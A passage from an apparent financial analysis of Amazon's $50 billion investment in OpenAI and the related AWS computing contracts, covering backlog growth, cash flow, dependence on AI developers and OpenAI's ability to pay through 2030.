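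The November contract is a stronger point in Amazon's favor because it came without an investment, so Amazon did not finance that part of the demand. The charge of circular financing applies mainly to the $100 billion expansion. Even there, OpenAI has acted in one respect like a real buyer. Amazon disclosed in its first-quarter report that the expansion includes "contractual obligations related to the performance of AWS chips". It did not specify the obligations, but they presumably protect OpenAI if Trainium falls short. A customer that was merely returning its investor's money would have little reason to negotiate such terms.

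The computers are also in demand. According to 鲍, Jassy told investors in October that AWS was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers took the capacity almost as soon as it was ready. He had said in the summer that Amazon could not meet all of that year's demand even with $220 billion of capital spending (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*). If OpenAI had stopped paying in late 2026, AWS could probably have rented the machines to someone else quite quickly.

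That protection might fail when Amazon needed it most. OpenAI is most likely to run out of money when investors have lost interest in AI generally, and other developers would then be cutting back too. Some of today's demand also comes from Anthropic, another company Amazon finances. High usage is good evidence that people want what the computers produce, but it does not show that they pay enough to cover OpenAI's bills, particularly as OpenAI still loses money.

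Sellers have long financed their buyers, often sensibly. Carmakers lend to people who buy their cars, and aircraft manufacturers help airlines pay for planes. A supplier may know its customer's business better than a bank does. The practice went badly wrong in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, when equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent new telephone companies money to buy their equipment. The loans let weak customers order more than they could ever pay for. Many of the new companies failed after 2000, and the manufacturers lost both the loans and the sales.

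OpenAI has far more customers than those telephone companies had, and Amazon gets a share of the profits if OpenAI succeeds. Jassy said on the day of the deal that he expected OpenAI to be "one of the very big winners" in the long term. If Amazon believes this, it had reason to buy the shares even without the cloud contract. But Amazon would have less reason to insist on a good price for shares that came with $100 billion of orders, so the price it agreed to pay is weak evidence of what they are worth.

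### Evidence that would decide the question

OpenAI's cash flow would be the most useful evidence for judging the investment. If the cash it receives from customers, after other costs, grows enough to cover its payments to AWS by the time Amazon's $50 billion would have run out, the investment was ordinary early funding. If OpenAI can pay AWS in 2029 only because its suppliers keep investing, the critics were right. The documents for a public listing would contain most of the figures needed.

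A listing would also give a more independent price for the shares, because public investors who receive no computing orders from OpenAI would judge whether $687.69 was reasonable. A single day's price would prove little, since enthusiasm for AI could inflate it too. But critics would find it hard to dismiss a price that held up for a year or two after Amazon and other early investors were free to sell.

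Undisclosed contract terms could also support the view that Amazon paid for orders. One would be a requirement that OpenAI spend a minimum amount at AWS before receiving the $35 billion. Another would be a Trainium price well above what unrelated customers of similar size pay, because Amazon would then be getting part of its investment back as inflated revenue. Large new orders from OpenAI without new money from Amazon would instead suggest that OpenAI wants the computing itself. The AWS agreement that OpenAI signed between July and October might be such an order, but Amazon disclosed neither its size nor its terms.

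## What Amazon has delivered and earned by December 2026

Amazon had paid for all its OpenAI shares by the end of July 2026. It is harder to tell how much computing Amazon has supplied to OpenAI, or how much it has earned from the deal, because its main figures combine all AWS customers.

### Delivery of the original capacity

OpenAI and AWS aimed to deploy all the capacity in the first contract before the end of 2026, but as of early December it is unclear whether AWS will meet that target. On 1 December, OpenAI published an update on its work with AWS. The summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026) covers products for AWS customers but does not include the number of GPUs AWS has installed for OpenAI. Outsiders also cannot easily match satellite images or building permits to the contract, because the companies did not name the sites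 when they signed it.

Amazon's overall figures suggest that it could. In October AWS was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or roughly 6,200 a day. At that pace, installing 300,000 chips would take seven weeks. Nvidia's GPUs made up less than half of the AI chips that Amazon received in the year to April. If they also made up less than half of the chips it installed, installing 300,000 of them would take at least 14 weeks and use AWS's entire supply of Nvidia GPUs during that time.

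Power should not have been an obstacle either. 300,000 GPUs need about 0.56 GW, and AWS added about 3.8 GW in the year before the deal, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). In April Amazon said it would deploy more than one million Nvidia GPUs, starting in 2026. OpenAI's order, estimated at 200,000 to 333,000 GPUs, would be a fifth to a third of that number.

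The main reason for doubt is that other customers wanted the same machines. *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that AWS could not meet all of its 2026 demand and that Jassy expected the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers were evidently waiting, but OpenAI had signed early and AWS had given it a date. AWS has probably installed most of the original capacity, though this is inferred from how much it was building, not from anything it has reported about OpenAI.

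Outsiders can't tell from AWS's sales how much of the computing capacity Amazon has delivered. At full capacity, the first contract would bring in about $1.4 billion a quarter, which is 3% of AWS's sales in the third quarter of 2026. If AWS had delivered only half of the GPUs, its total sales would have been about 1.5% lower, a difference too small to notice from outside the company.

If OpenAI pays only for capacity that AWS has delivered, and AWS added OpenAI's machines at a steady pace from November 2025 to the end of 2026, Amazon would have earned roughly $3 billion from the contract by early December, or 8% of the $38 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic's contract charges only for delivered capacity. The second contract has probably brought in much less, since OpenAI's use of Trainium starts to grow only in 2027.

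### OpenAI's products on AWS

AWS has also been selling OpenAI's products to its own customers. The range has grown quickly since the limited preview in April.

| Date in 2026 | What AWS customers could buy or try |
|---|---|
| 28 April | OpenAI's models, Codex and Bedrock Managed Agents, in a limited preview |
| June | OpenAI's models and Codex, now open to AWS customers generally |
| August to October | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, two security models, web search for OpenAI's models, and a public preview of Managed Agents |
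| November | ChatGPT Enterprise, through an easier purchase on AWS Marketplace |
| 1 December | GPT-6 Cyber, for eligible customers |

When the models became generally available, OpenAI said this removed one of the biggest barriers for large companies, which is getting a new supplier through their security, purchasing and billing rules. The November change took the same approach with ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT for companies. AWS Marketplace is an online store where AWS customers buy other companies' software through their AWS bill.

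OpenAI (2026) wrote on 1 December that in less than six months its models had grown faster on Bedrock than any other provider's. That is easier for a newcomer, which starts from almost nothing. Amazon reported in October that customers were processing nearly 17 times as many tokens on Bedrock as a year earlier, but that figure covers every developer's models. Neither statement shows how much money OpenAI's models bring in.

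There is better evidence that large companies are using them. *AWS, OpenAI team up on cyber security* (Mzekandaba, 2026) lists JPMorgan Chase, the drug maker Amgen and the software companies Autodesk and Box among the customers. An executive at AlphaSense, a customer that sells research tools to investors, said a team of investment bankers can ask an agent a question about a company and get back a complete memo with sources. Altman said OpenAI had expected a lot of demand but "didn't anticipate it was going to be this much". He was speaking at Amazon's own conference, though, and gave no numbers.

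Progress on the two products that OpenAI promised AWS in February has been slower. Bedrock Managed Agents, apparently the renamed Stateful Runtime Environment, was still in public preview on 1 December, though the companies had planned to launch it within a few months. Newsroom America's summary of the December announcement does not mention the other product, Frontier.

### The announcements of 1 December

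Altman joined AWS's Matt Garman at re:Invent, Amazon's annual cloud conference in Las Vegas, mainly to present security products. Garman told the audience that the technology industry recorded 18,000 new software vulnerabilities in 2020 and now records about that many every month. He said the time attackers need to exploit a new one has fallen from months to two minutes.

The companies announced four things:

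- **Security models.** Eligible customers can use GPT-6 Cyber on Bedrock to look for flaws in their own software and test their defenses. JPMorgan Chase uses OpenAI's security models to stage attacks on its own systems. A newer model, GPT-6.2 Cyber, will follow.
- **Credits.** OpenAI will pay for up to $25 million of AWS credits for customers in essential services. Each can receive $50,000, so the money is enough for 500 customers. The credits expire at the end of March 2027.
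- **A link between two security tools.** AWS Continuum finds vulnerabilities in a customer's code. It will connect to OpenAI's Daybreak, which helps the customer decide what to fix first and test the repairs.
- **Joint engineering teams.** Engineers from both companies will work with customers inside the customers' own AWS systems.

These are useful additions to what AWS sells, but they are small compared with the computing contracts. The credits equal less than 0.1% of the original $38 billion. *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* (Haranas, 2026) lists the security models as one of eight major launches at the conference, alongside Amazon's own model Ergo, which competes with OpenAI's models.

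Altman also said that OpenAI aims to release its security models on Bedrock and its own service on the same day. Under the April agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI's products ship first on Azure, except for products that Microsoft does not support. If OpenAI does this, either the exception covers these models or Azure's head start can be just a few hours.

### Two separate flows of money

OpenAI is a customer of AWS when it rents computers and a supplier to AWS when Bedrock customers use its models.

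| | OpenAI rents computers | AWS customers use OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays AWS | OpenAI | Banks, software companies and other AWS customers |
| What sets the amount | A commitment of $138 billion under two contracts | Mainly how much each customer uses |
| Who keeps the money | AWS | AWS and OpenAI share it |
| Effect on AWS's backlog | Large when OpenAI signs | Small or none, unless a customer commits to spend more |

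How AWS and OpenAI split sales of OpenAI's models through Bedrock is not known. If OpenAI's share were 70%, for example, and an insurer spent $1 million on the models, AWS would bill the insurer, keep $300,000 and pass $700,000 to OpenAI. AWS's earnings also depend on which machines run the models. If they run on machines that OpenAI already rents, AWS collects the rent as well as its share of the sale. If they run on other AWS machines, the $300,000 may have to cover the cost of the chips and electricity.

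Amazon could record the sale as either $1 million or $300,000 of revenue. When another company sells goods in Amazon's online store, Amazon counts only its commission and fees. It might treat ChatGPT Enterprise the same way, since AWS acts mostly as a shop for it. AWS does more of the work for models on Bedrock, so it has a stronger case for counting their full price.

A sale on Bedrock often adds nothing to the backlog, because the insurer may already have committed to spend the money at AWS. The sale may still persuade the insurer to sign a larger commitment next time. OpenAI can also use its $700,000 from the sale to pay AWS for computing. This is healthier for Amazon than a payment OpenAI makes with investors' money, because the money comes from a customer that wanted the product.

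### How the contracts changed AWS's backlog

AWS's backlog almost tripled in a year, from $200 billion to $578 billion. Most of the increase came from the largest contracts signed in each quarter.

| End of quarter | Backlog | Increase | Main contracts signed in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $200 billion | | |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $244 billion | $44 billion | OpenAI, $38 billion over seven years |
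| First quarter of 2026 | $364 billion | $120 billion | OpenAI, $100 billion over eight years |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $496 billion | $132 billion | Anthropic, at least $110 billion over ten years |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $578 billion | $82 billion | Many, including a new one with OpenAI |

The first figure comes from MarketBeat, the second from Amazon's annual report, and the third from a summary of the April earnings call by Belcourt, a stock-data site. The Belcourt summary is a weaker source than the others. The fourth figure comes from Chen (2026), *AWS backlog reaches US$496 billion; Amazon to double power capacity by end-2027*, and the last from 鲍.

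The match is close in three of the four quarters, where one new contract equals more than 80% of the increase. According to Belcourt, the figure for the first quarter of 2026 left out the Anthropic deal, which Amazon announced in April. That fits the large jump in the next quarter. The match for the end of 2025 is less certain because Amazon had also signed several deals in October that it had not yet announced.

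The increases in the backlog understate how much AWS sold, because the backlog also shrinks as AWS earns the revenue. AWS had $46 billion of sales in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that came out of the backlog, customers must have signed about $105 billion of new contracts for the total to rise by $82 billion. The quarter had no announced contract as large as the earlier ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, so demand from other customers may have been strong. But OpenAI's new agreement, whose size Amazon did not disclose, could account for a good part of the growth.

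The backlog has also grown much faster than sales. In the third quarter of 2025 it equaled about a year and a half of AWS's revenue at that quarter's rate, and a year later more than three years. Long contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic are part of the reason, because a ten-year contract adds far more to the backlog than to the next year's revenue.

### Revenue, spending and cash

AWS's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were $46.0 billion, up 39.3% from a year earlier. That was its fastest growth in almost five years and nearly double the 20% growth in the third quarter of 2025. Quarterly operating income rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion over the same period.

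OpenAI's first contract can account for only a small part of this growth. Even if AWS had already delivered everything, the contract would have added about four percentage points to the growth rate, and AWS would still have grown by about 35% without it. OpenAI may have spent more than the average, and its other agreements and its sales on Bedrock would add to the figure, but most of the growth came from elsewhere. Jassy expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and the Trainium contract should contribute more then.

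Amazon's spending has grown even faster. D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that the company expects capital spending of about $220 billion in 2026, compared with $128 billion in 2025. The total includes robots and satellites, but most of it is for AWS. In February Amazon planned to spend $200 billion. It raised the figure in July because memory and other components had become more expensive, so the extra $20 billion buys little extra capacity.

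Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus what it spends on buildings and equipment. In the twelve months to September 2026, Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion, 29% more than in the previous twelve months. Its net spending on property and equipment was $210.7 billion, so its free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion, down from plus $14.8 billion a year earlier.

The OpenAI contract shows why Amazon's profits can rise while its cash falls. SemiAnalysis estimates that a rack of 72 GPUs costs $3.9 million. At that price, 300,000 GPUs would cost Amazon about $16 billion, excluding buildings and power supply. Amazon has to pay most of that when it buys the machines. If AWS has delivered at a steady pace, OpenAI would have paid about $3 billion so far, so the contract would have reduced Amazon's cash by about $13 billion.

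The contract could already look profitable in Amazon's accounts. If Amazon spreads the $16 billion cost over five years, it records about $3.3 billion a year. OpenAI's payments average $5.4 billion a year, which leaves about $2.1 billion for electricity, buildings, staff and profit. Amazon recovers the cash it spent only if OpenAI keeps paying for several years.

This contract accounts for perhaps 5% to 8% of one year's capital spending, so it did not push Amazon's free cash flow below zero by itself. The Trainium contract could have a larger effect, because Amazon will have to buy and install many of OpenAI's Trainium chips before OpenAI pays for using them. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027.

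Amazon's shares fell 5% in after-hours trading following the October results and were later down 7%. Herrera (2026), in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*, attributes investors' worry to spending on data centers and weaker advertising results. A year earlier, investors had welcomed the $38 billion contract as a sign that AWS was catching up in AI. By October 2026 there was little doubt about the demand, and investors were looking more closely at the cost of meeting it.

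### Dependence on two AI developers

The announced contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic add up to at least $248 billion, or about 43% of AWS's backlog. This is an estimate, not a figure from Amazon. The true share would be a little lower after subtracting revenue already earned, and higher if it includes Anthropic's older contracts or OpenAI's newest one. Microsoft's backlog was similarly concentrated in January 2026, when OpenAI alone accounted for 45% of it.

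Webull's *Amazon*, a stock analysis, argues that the two developers put AWS's backlog "on shakier ground". It estimates that they have committed to pay AWS about $27 billion a year, equal to 38% of their combined annual revenue in May 2026. They also owe large sums to other cloud companies. The $27 billion is about 15% of AWS's current annual sales, so the two developers matter much more to its future growth than to its present income.

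Without those contracts, AWS's backlog would be about $330 billion, still 65% more than the total a year earlier, so AWS is not relying on OpenAI and Anthropic for all its growth. But Statementdog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026) reports that Amazon includes the whole backlog in its plans for new capacity, and that customers had already reserved most of the capacity for 2027 and 2028. If OpenAI or Anthropic cut its order late, Amazon might already have bought the chips to fill it.

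Jassy answers that customers take new capacity almost as fast as AWS installs it. This is a good response to the fear that Amazon is building too much for today's market, but a weaker one to the fear that it relies on too few customers, because OpenAI and Anthropic are among those taking the capacity. Jassy did not say how much of it went to them.

Bedrock's growth is more reassuring. Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much on it as a year earlier, and most of them have profitable businesses outside AI. Jassy expects that within two or three years, six to eight models will each be able to handle at least 95% of the work customers need. If he is right and one developer fails, many Bedrock customers could switch to another model and stay with AWS. But their demand might not fill the large clusters the failed developer had rented for training.

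The Anthropic part of the backlog also looks firmer than the OpenAI part, because Anthropic has published a minimum payment of $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036. Both commitments still depend on the customer's ability to pay, and Amazon has put its own money into both customers. Besides its $50 billion in OpenAI, it has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $15 billion more.

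## Whether OpenAI can pay

Amazon will earn OpenAI's part of its backlog only if OpenAI can keep paying into the 2030s, which was in doubt from the start. On the day of the first AWS contract, Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Inks $38 Billion Deal With OpenAI for Nvidia Chips* (2025) put OpenAI's infrastructure commitments at $1.4 trillion. OpenAI's revenue for all of 2025 was about $13 billion, and at that rate it would have needed more than a century to take in that much.

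Sam Altman replied on X three days later that he expected OpenAI's annualized revenue to pass $20 billion by the end of the year and reach hundreds of billions by 2030. He wrote that the $1.4 trillion covered about eight years, and that OpenAI might also raise more equity or debt, or sell computing capacity to other companies. He did not want government guarantees for OpenAI's data centers.

Annualized revenue, or the "run rate", extends a short recent period to a full year. A company that takes in $2 billion in a month has a run rate of $24 billion, even if it earned much less over the previous twelve months. That is how Altman could speak of $20 billion in a year when OpenAI's revenue was $13 billion. His short-term forecast looks sound. *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (张, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that OpenAI had revenue of about $5.7 billion in the first quarter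 of 2026, or $22.8 billion annualized. But $1.4 trillion over eight years is $175 billion a year, so most of Altman's answer depended on future growth.

### OpenAI's main suppliers

The table lists each supplier's terms as the companies announced them or the press first reported them. It also includes the AWS expansion. Some terms may have changed since. CoreWeave rents out GPUs, Cerebras runs AI models on its own very large chips, AMD competes with Nvidia, and Broadcom helps other companies develop chips.

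| Supplier | Sum or power | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion | About five years from 2027 | Contract signed in 2025 |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | Not announced | Contract signed in October 2025 |
| AWS | $138 billion, including about 2 GW of Trainium | Seven years for $38 billion, eight for $100 billion | Nvidia capacity due by the end of 2026, Trainium from 2027 |
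| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | Through 2031 | Three contracts signed in 2025 |
| Cerebras | More than $10 billion for 0.75 GW | Through 2028 | Contract signed in January 2026 |
| AMD | 6 GW of chips | Several years from late 2026 | In stages, starting with 1 GW |
| Broadcom | 10 GW of chips designed by OpenAI | Through 2029 | In stages |
| Nvidia | At least 10 GW of systems | From late 2026 | Letter of intent, September 2025 |

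The five contracts with a dollar figure total about $720 billion, close to the $730 billion that AIStockWire counted. AWS accounts for 19% of this, Microsoft for 35% and Oracle for 42%, so whether OpenAI can pay AWS depends mostly on what it owes other companies.

The deals in the table can't be added up to a meaningful total, partly because some overlap. *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity* (Dina, 2026) describes a six-year contract with a small cloud company under OpenAI's partnership with AMD, so the contract's 0.457 GW is presumably part of AMD's six gigawatts. Similarly, an Nvidia GPU in an AWS building could count toward both Nvidia's ten gigawatts and the AWS contract.

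The deals also differ in how binding they are. A letter of intent describes a plan but usually doesn't oblige anyone to buy. An agreement in stages may end after the first stage, so AMD could supply as little as one gigawatt or as much as six. The deals also cover different periods, and $10 billion due by 2028 is more urgent than $10 billion due in 2033.

OpenAI's own accounts are a better measure of what it must pay. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*, puts its purchase commitments at about $665 billion, mostly for computing. That is less than half of $1.4 trillion, so much of the larger figure seems to have been plans rather than commitments. 张 calls the $665 billion irrevocable and says it runs to 2030. The AWS contracts run past 2030, so some of the money may be due after that.

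None of the $665 billion counts as debt. OpenAI had no debt at the end of March 2026, and its capital spending for the quarter was only $46 million, because Amazon and other suppliers buy the machines and construct the buildings. OpenAI still has to pay these suppliers for the computing.

### A lower spending target, then a higher one

In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, as 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席财务官“放暖风* (2026) reports. The original $1.4 trillion plan covered a longer period, so the cut was smaller than it looked. At an even $175 billion a year, the original plan would have cost $875 billion from 2026 to 2030. The cut was therefore at most about a third, and probably less, because OpenAI would have spent more in the later years than in the early ones.

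The lower target did not last either. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that a presentation OpenAI prepared in July gave $856 billion for computing and infrastructure through 2030. Stan cautions that the February figure of $600 billion covered computing alone, so part of the increase may come from the broader definition. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, puts computing agreements at about $750 billion through 2030. By any of these figures, OpenAI still planned to spend far more than it earned, and the July figure implies a pace close to the one Altman had defended in November 2025.

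### Revenue and losses since the first contract

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 show $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of expenses, according to *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). The operating loss was $20.9 billion, but the net loss reached $38.5 billion, mainly because of accounting charges in the year of the corporate restructuring. Revenue did exceed OpenAI's target of $10 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026).

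| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $13.1 billion | $20.9 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $5.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $12.3 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $10.0 billion | $13.5 billion |

OpenAI also reports an adjusted operating loss, which is smaller, probably because it leaves out employees' stock pay. It was $10.1 billion in the second quarter and $10.9 billion in the third, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The adjusted loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.51 to $1.09.

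This is progress, but costs still rose by more than revenue. Between the two quarters, revenue rose by $3.3 billion and adjusted costs by $4.1 billion, or about $1.24 for each extra dollar of revenue. If that continued, the loss would keep shrinking as a share of revenue but growing in dollars. Less than half of the cost comes from serving customers. In the first quarter, OpenAI had $2.2 billion left after the direct costs of its products and spent $8.6 billion on research and development. It could in principle cut research, but not quickly if it has already reserved the computers.

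Growth then stalled. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below OpenAI's internal expectations. OpenAI replied that its advertising business was "scaling rapidly" and that its run rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. The third-quarter figure does not address the slowdown, which began after that quarter ended.

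Two months is a short time, and the run rate is a rough measure. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI calculates it by combining income from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year. An unusually busy month could raise the figure, and a quiet one could hide growth in subscriptions.

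The stall hardly threatens OpenAI's 2026 revenue forecast. If its run rate stayed at $50 billion, OpenAI would take in $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, close to the $13 billion it expected, and about $35 billion for the year.

The forecast for 2027 is much more doubtful. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects revenue to triple to about $105 billion. To reach that, if the run rate is still $50 billion in January, it will have to grow by almost 12% every month, or about 40% a quarter, and end the year near $190 billion. In the first three quarters of 2026, OpenAI managed 36%, 18% and almost 50%.

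### Cash, new funding and the planned listing

OpenAI can lose money and still pay AWS as long as it has cash. It ended 2025 with almost $25 billion in cash, then raised $122 billion in the funding round that Amazon joined. At the end of September 2026 it still had more than $100 billion, according to 杨. Forlini's source said OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet, which may include investments as well as cash.

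OpenAI is burning cash faster than it planned. In February it expected to burn $25 billion in 2026, up from $8 billion in 2025. It now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

Suppose OpenAI had $100 billion at the end of September and burned $15 billion in the last quarter of 2026. If 2027 then went as forecast, it would end that year with about $45 billion. The forecast presumably includes its payments to AWS, so OpenAI could pay AWS through 2027 without raising more money.

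That changes if revenue in 2027 is $65 billion, which would still be 86% more than in 2026. OpenAI would take in $40 billion less than planned and, at a 20% revenue share, owe Microsoft about $8 billion less, but its reserved computers would cost the same. It would then burn about $72 billion and have only $13 billion left at the end of 2027.

Even if everything goes to plan, OpenAI will need more money later. Its July presentation projected negative free cash flow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. The cash it had at the start of 2026 and the $122 billion round cover about $147 billion of that, so OpenAI would still have to raise roughly $131 billion.

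Investors have become harder to persuade. OpenAI has been trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Forlini reports that it was struggling even after lowering both the amount and the valuation. OpenAI can borrow, but borrowing is expensive because it has no credit rating from the main agencies. Suppliers may help again. In July, OpenAI was discussing up to $250 billion of support from Nvidia for a lease on a large data center in Ohio, which would be another case of circular financing.

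A stock market listing could raise much more. OpenAI announced in June that it had filed confidentially for one, but wrote that the listing "may be a while" because some things were easier as a private company, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. By November it had put the listing off until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

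Anthropic's listing in November raised $81 billion according to Landymore and more than $100 billion according to Dina, which shows how much investors will put into an AI developer. The lower sum would cover two years of OpenAI's cash burn at the 2027 rate. But Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI and a much smaller operating loss in the third quarter, $567 million against $13.5 billion. An investor in both companies told the Financial Times that their valuations "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another". Two investors thought OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion. That could still be well above the $852 billion valuation at which it last raised money, so the price is a less pressing concern than whether OpenAI can sell enough shares before its cash runs low.

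### How much of OpenAI's revenue AWS would take

If OpenAI spread its payments evenly, it would pay AWS about $17.9 billion a year while both contracts run. That is 45% of its annualized third-quarter revenue of $40 billion, or 36% of the $50 billion run rate.

OpenAI has had a heavier financial burden than this before. In 2025, its expenses to Microsoft were $17.2 billion, or 132% of its revenue, and investors covered the difference.

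The next table shows the AWS bill as a share of OpenAI's revenue on three paths. In the first, revenue stays at $50 billion. In the second, it grows by 30% a year from that level. The third follows OpenAI's forecasts of $105 billion in 2027 and $350 billion in 2030, with steady growth in between. All three use the same illustrative schedule as before, in which payments for the expansion start slowly.

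| Year | Payment to AWS | Revenue stays at $50 billion | Revenue grows 30% a year | OpenAI's forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $10.4 billion | 21% | 16% | 10% |
| 2028 | $15.4 billion | 31% | 18% | 10% |
| 2029 | $22.4 billion | 45% | 20% | 10% |
| 2030 | $22.4 billion | 45% | 16% | 6% |

With an even schedule, the share in 2027 would be 36%, 28% or 17%. A slow start therefore helps OpenAI most in the next two years, when its cash matters most, and moves the strain to 2029.

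If AWS were OpenAI's only large supplier, OpenAI could probably afford the deal in either scenario where its revenue grows. Its commitments as a whole are much harder to meet. With 30% annual growth, OpenAI would take in about $437 billion from 2026 through 2030, far less than the $665 billion it has committed to spend. To reach $665 billion, revenue would have to grow by just over 50% a year from $50 billion, and that would leave nothing for salaries, marketing or Microsoft's share. OpenAI's own forecasts add up to about $880 billion in revenue, which would pay the suppliers and leave about $215 billion for everything else.

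These totals slightly understate OpenAI's ability to pay if part of the $665 billion falls due after 2030, and overstate it if OpenAI signs the further contracts implied by its July figure of $856 billion.

### What Anthropic's listing documents disclose

OpenAI's flexibility depends on contract terms that neither company has published, including whether it must pay a minimum each year, whether it may rent unused machines to others, and whether AWS holds a deposit or other security. Anthropic's listing documents show that Amazon's agreement with Anthropic, a similar customer, sets a minimum of $110 billion over ten years. Anthropic must pay even for computers it doesn't use, but only once Amazon has delivered them.

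Amazon would have had good reason to ask OpenAI for terms similar to Anthropic's, since it takes the same risk when it builds for either company. 张 describes OpenAI's commitments as irrevocable, which also suggests similar terms. But OpenAI signed its first contract half a year before Anthropic's large one and was buying a different mix of chips, so the terms could differ considerably.

Anthropic's documents also show how poorly an AI developer's income can match its bills. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of cloud computing, much of which it must pay for regardless of how much it uses. With leases on chips, the total could reach $750 billion. Many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers were contractually committed to about $10.8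 billion of future spending, and Anthropic's cloud commitments were about 44 times that amount.

Consumer subscriptions brought in about 60% of OpenAI's revenue in early 2026, and most subscribers can cancel within a month.

Kahn argues that the mismatch puts Anthropic under pressure to keep its customers' spending growing. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments. Developers pay the same for reserved computers whether they use them or not, so they have a reason to release products sooner and to cut prices if computers are idle. In July OpenAI cut the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%, though competition from cheaper models is enough to explain the cut.

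Anthropic offers large customers a lower price if they sign contracts for several years with a minimum spend and no right to cancel. This makes its income more predictable and should reduce its need to chase sales from month to month. So far the remedy is small, as the $10.8 billion shows. Friar says OpenAI commits capital in stages as demand appears. That would reduce the pressure at its source, but it is hard to reconcile with $665 billion of commitments at a company with $35 billion of annual revenue.

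### If revenue falls short

If OpenAI could not pay in full, it and Amazon would probably negotiate a new agreement. OpenAI and Microsoft changed their terms three times between January 2025 and April 2026, and the last time they settled while Microsoft was considering a lawsuit. Amazon is now also a large shareholder in OpenAI and would damage its own investment by forcing the company into bankruptcy.

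The two companies could, for example, stretch the $100 billion expansion from eight years to twelve. Its average cost would fall from $12.5 billion to $8.3 billion a year, and OpenAI's total annual AWS bill would fall from $17.9 billion to about $13.7 billion. Amazon's backlog would stay the same, but the contract would be worth less because Amazon would wait longer for its money while the chips aged.

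Amazon could also delay delivery. Delaying Trainium chips that it has not yet made would cost it little, because it could spend less on new equipment, but a delay would not help with the Nvidia machines that are already running. Amazon's exposure to OpenAI therefore grows as it builds, and a payment shortfall in 2029 would hurt it more than one in 2027.

Somebody else could use the machines. OpenAI might rent them out itself, as Altman suggested in 2025, or AWS might take them back. If OpenAI gave up 150,000 Nvidia GPUs for which it was paying $2.07 an hour each, AWS would have to replace about $2.7 billion a year in revenue. Renting them out again at $1.50 an hour would bring in about $750 million a year less than OpenAI had been paying, while $2.50 would bring in over $550 million more.

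Rental prices rose strongly in early 2026, and Amazon could easily have rented OpenAI's capacity to other customers then. By December, The Information was reporting unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. Amazon's Trainium chips would be harder to rent out than Nvidia's GPUs because fewer developers have software that runs on them, and Anthropic, the obvious customer, has large commitments of its own.

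If OpenAI failed, Amazon would lose money. US bankruptcy law generally lets a company abandon a contract, and the supplier then claims damages alongside the other unsecured creditors. OpenAI had no debt in March 2026, so AWS would have had few lenders ahead of it. If OpenAI borrows against its assets to pay for its growth, those lenders would be ahead of AWS. Amazon's $50 billion of shares would rank behind all the creditors, including AWS.

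Investors already treat some suppliers as a bet on OpenAI's revenue. On 8 October 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annual revenue run rate was nearly $50 billion, below the figure of about $70 billion that had been circulating. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day and Oracle's fell 6%, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). OpenAI's sales had not dropped; investors had adjusted the $70 billion figure upward to match the way Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners. CoreWeave fell another 12% on 4 December, after the report that growth had stalled. Amazon has large businesses that do not depend on OpenAI, so it could survive a default that might ruin a smaller supplier.
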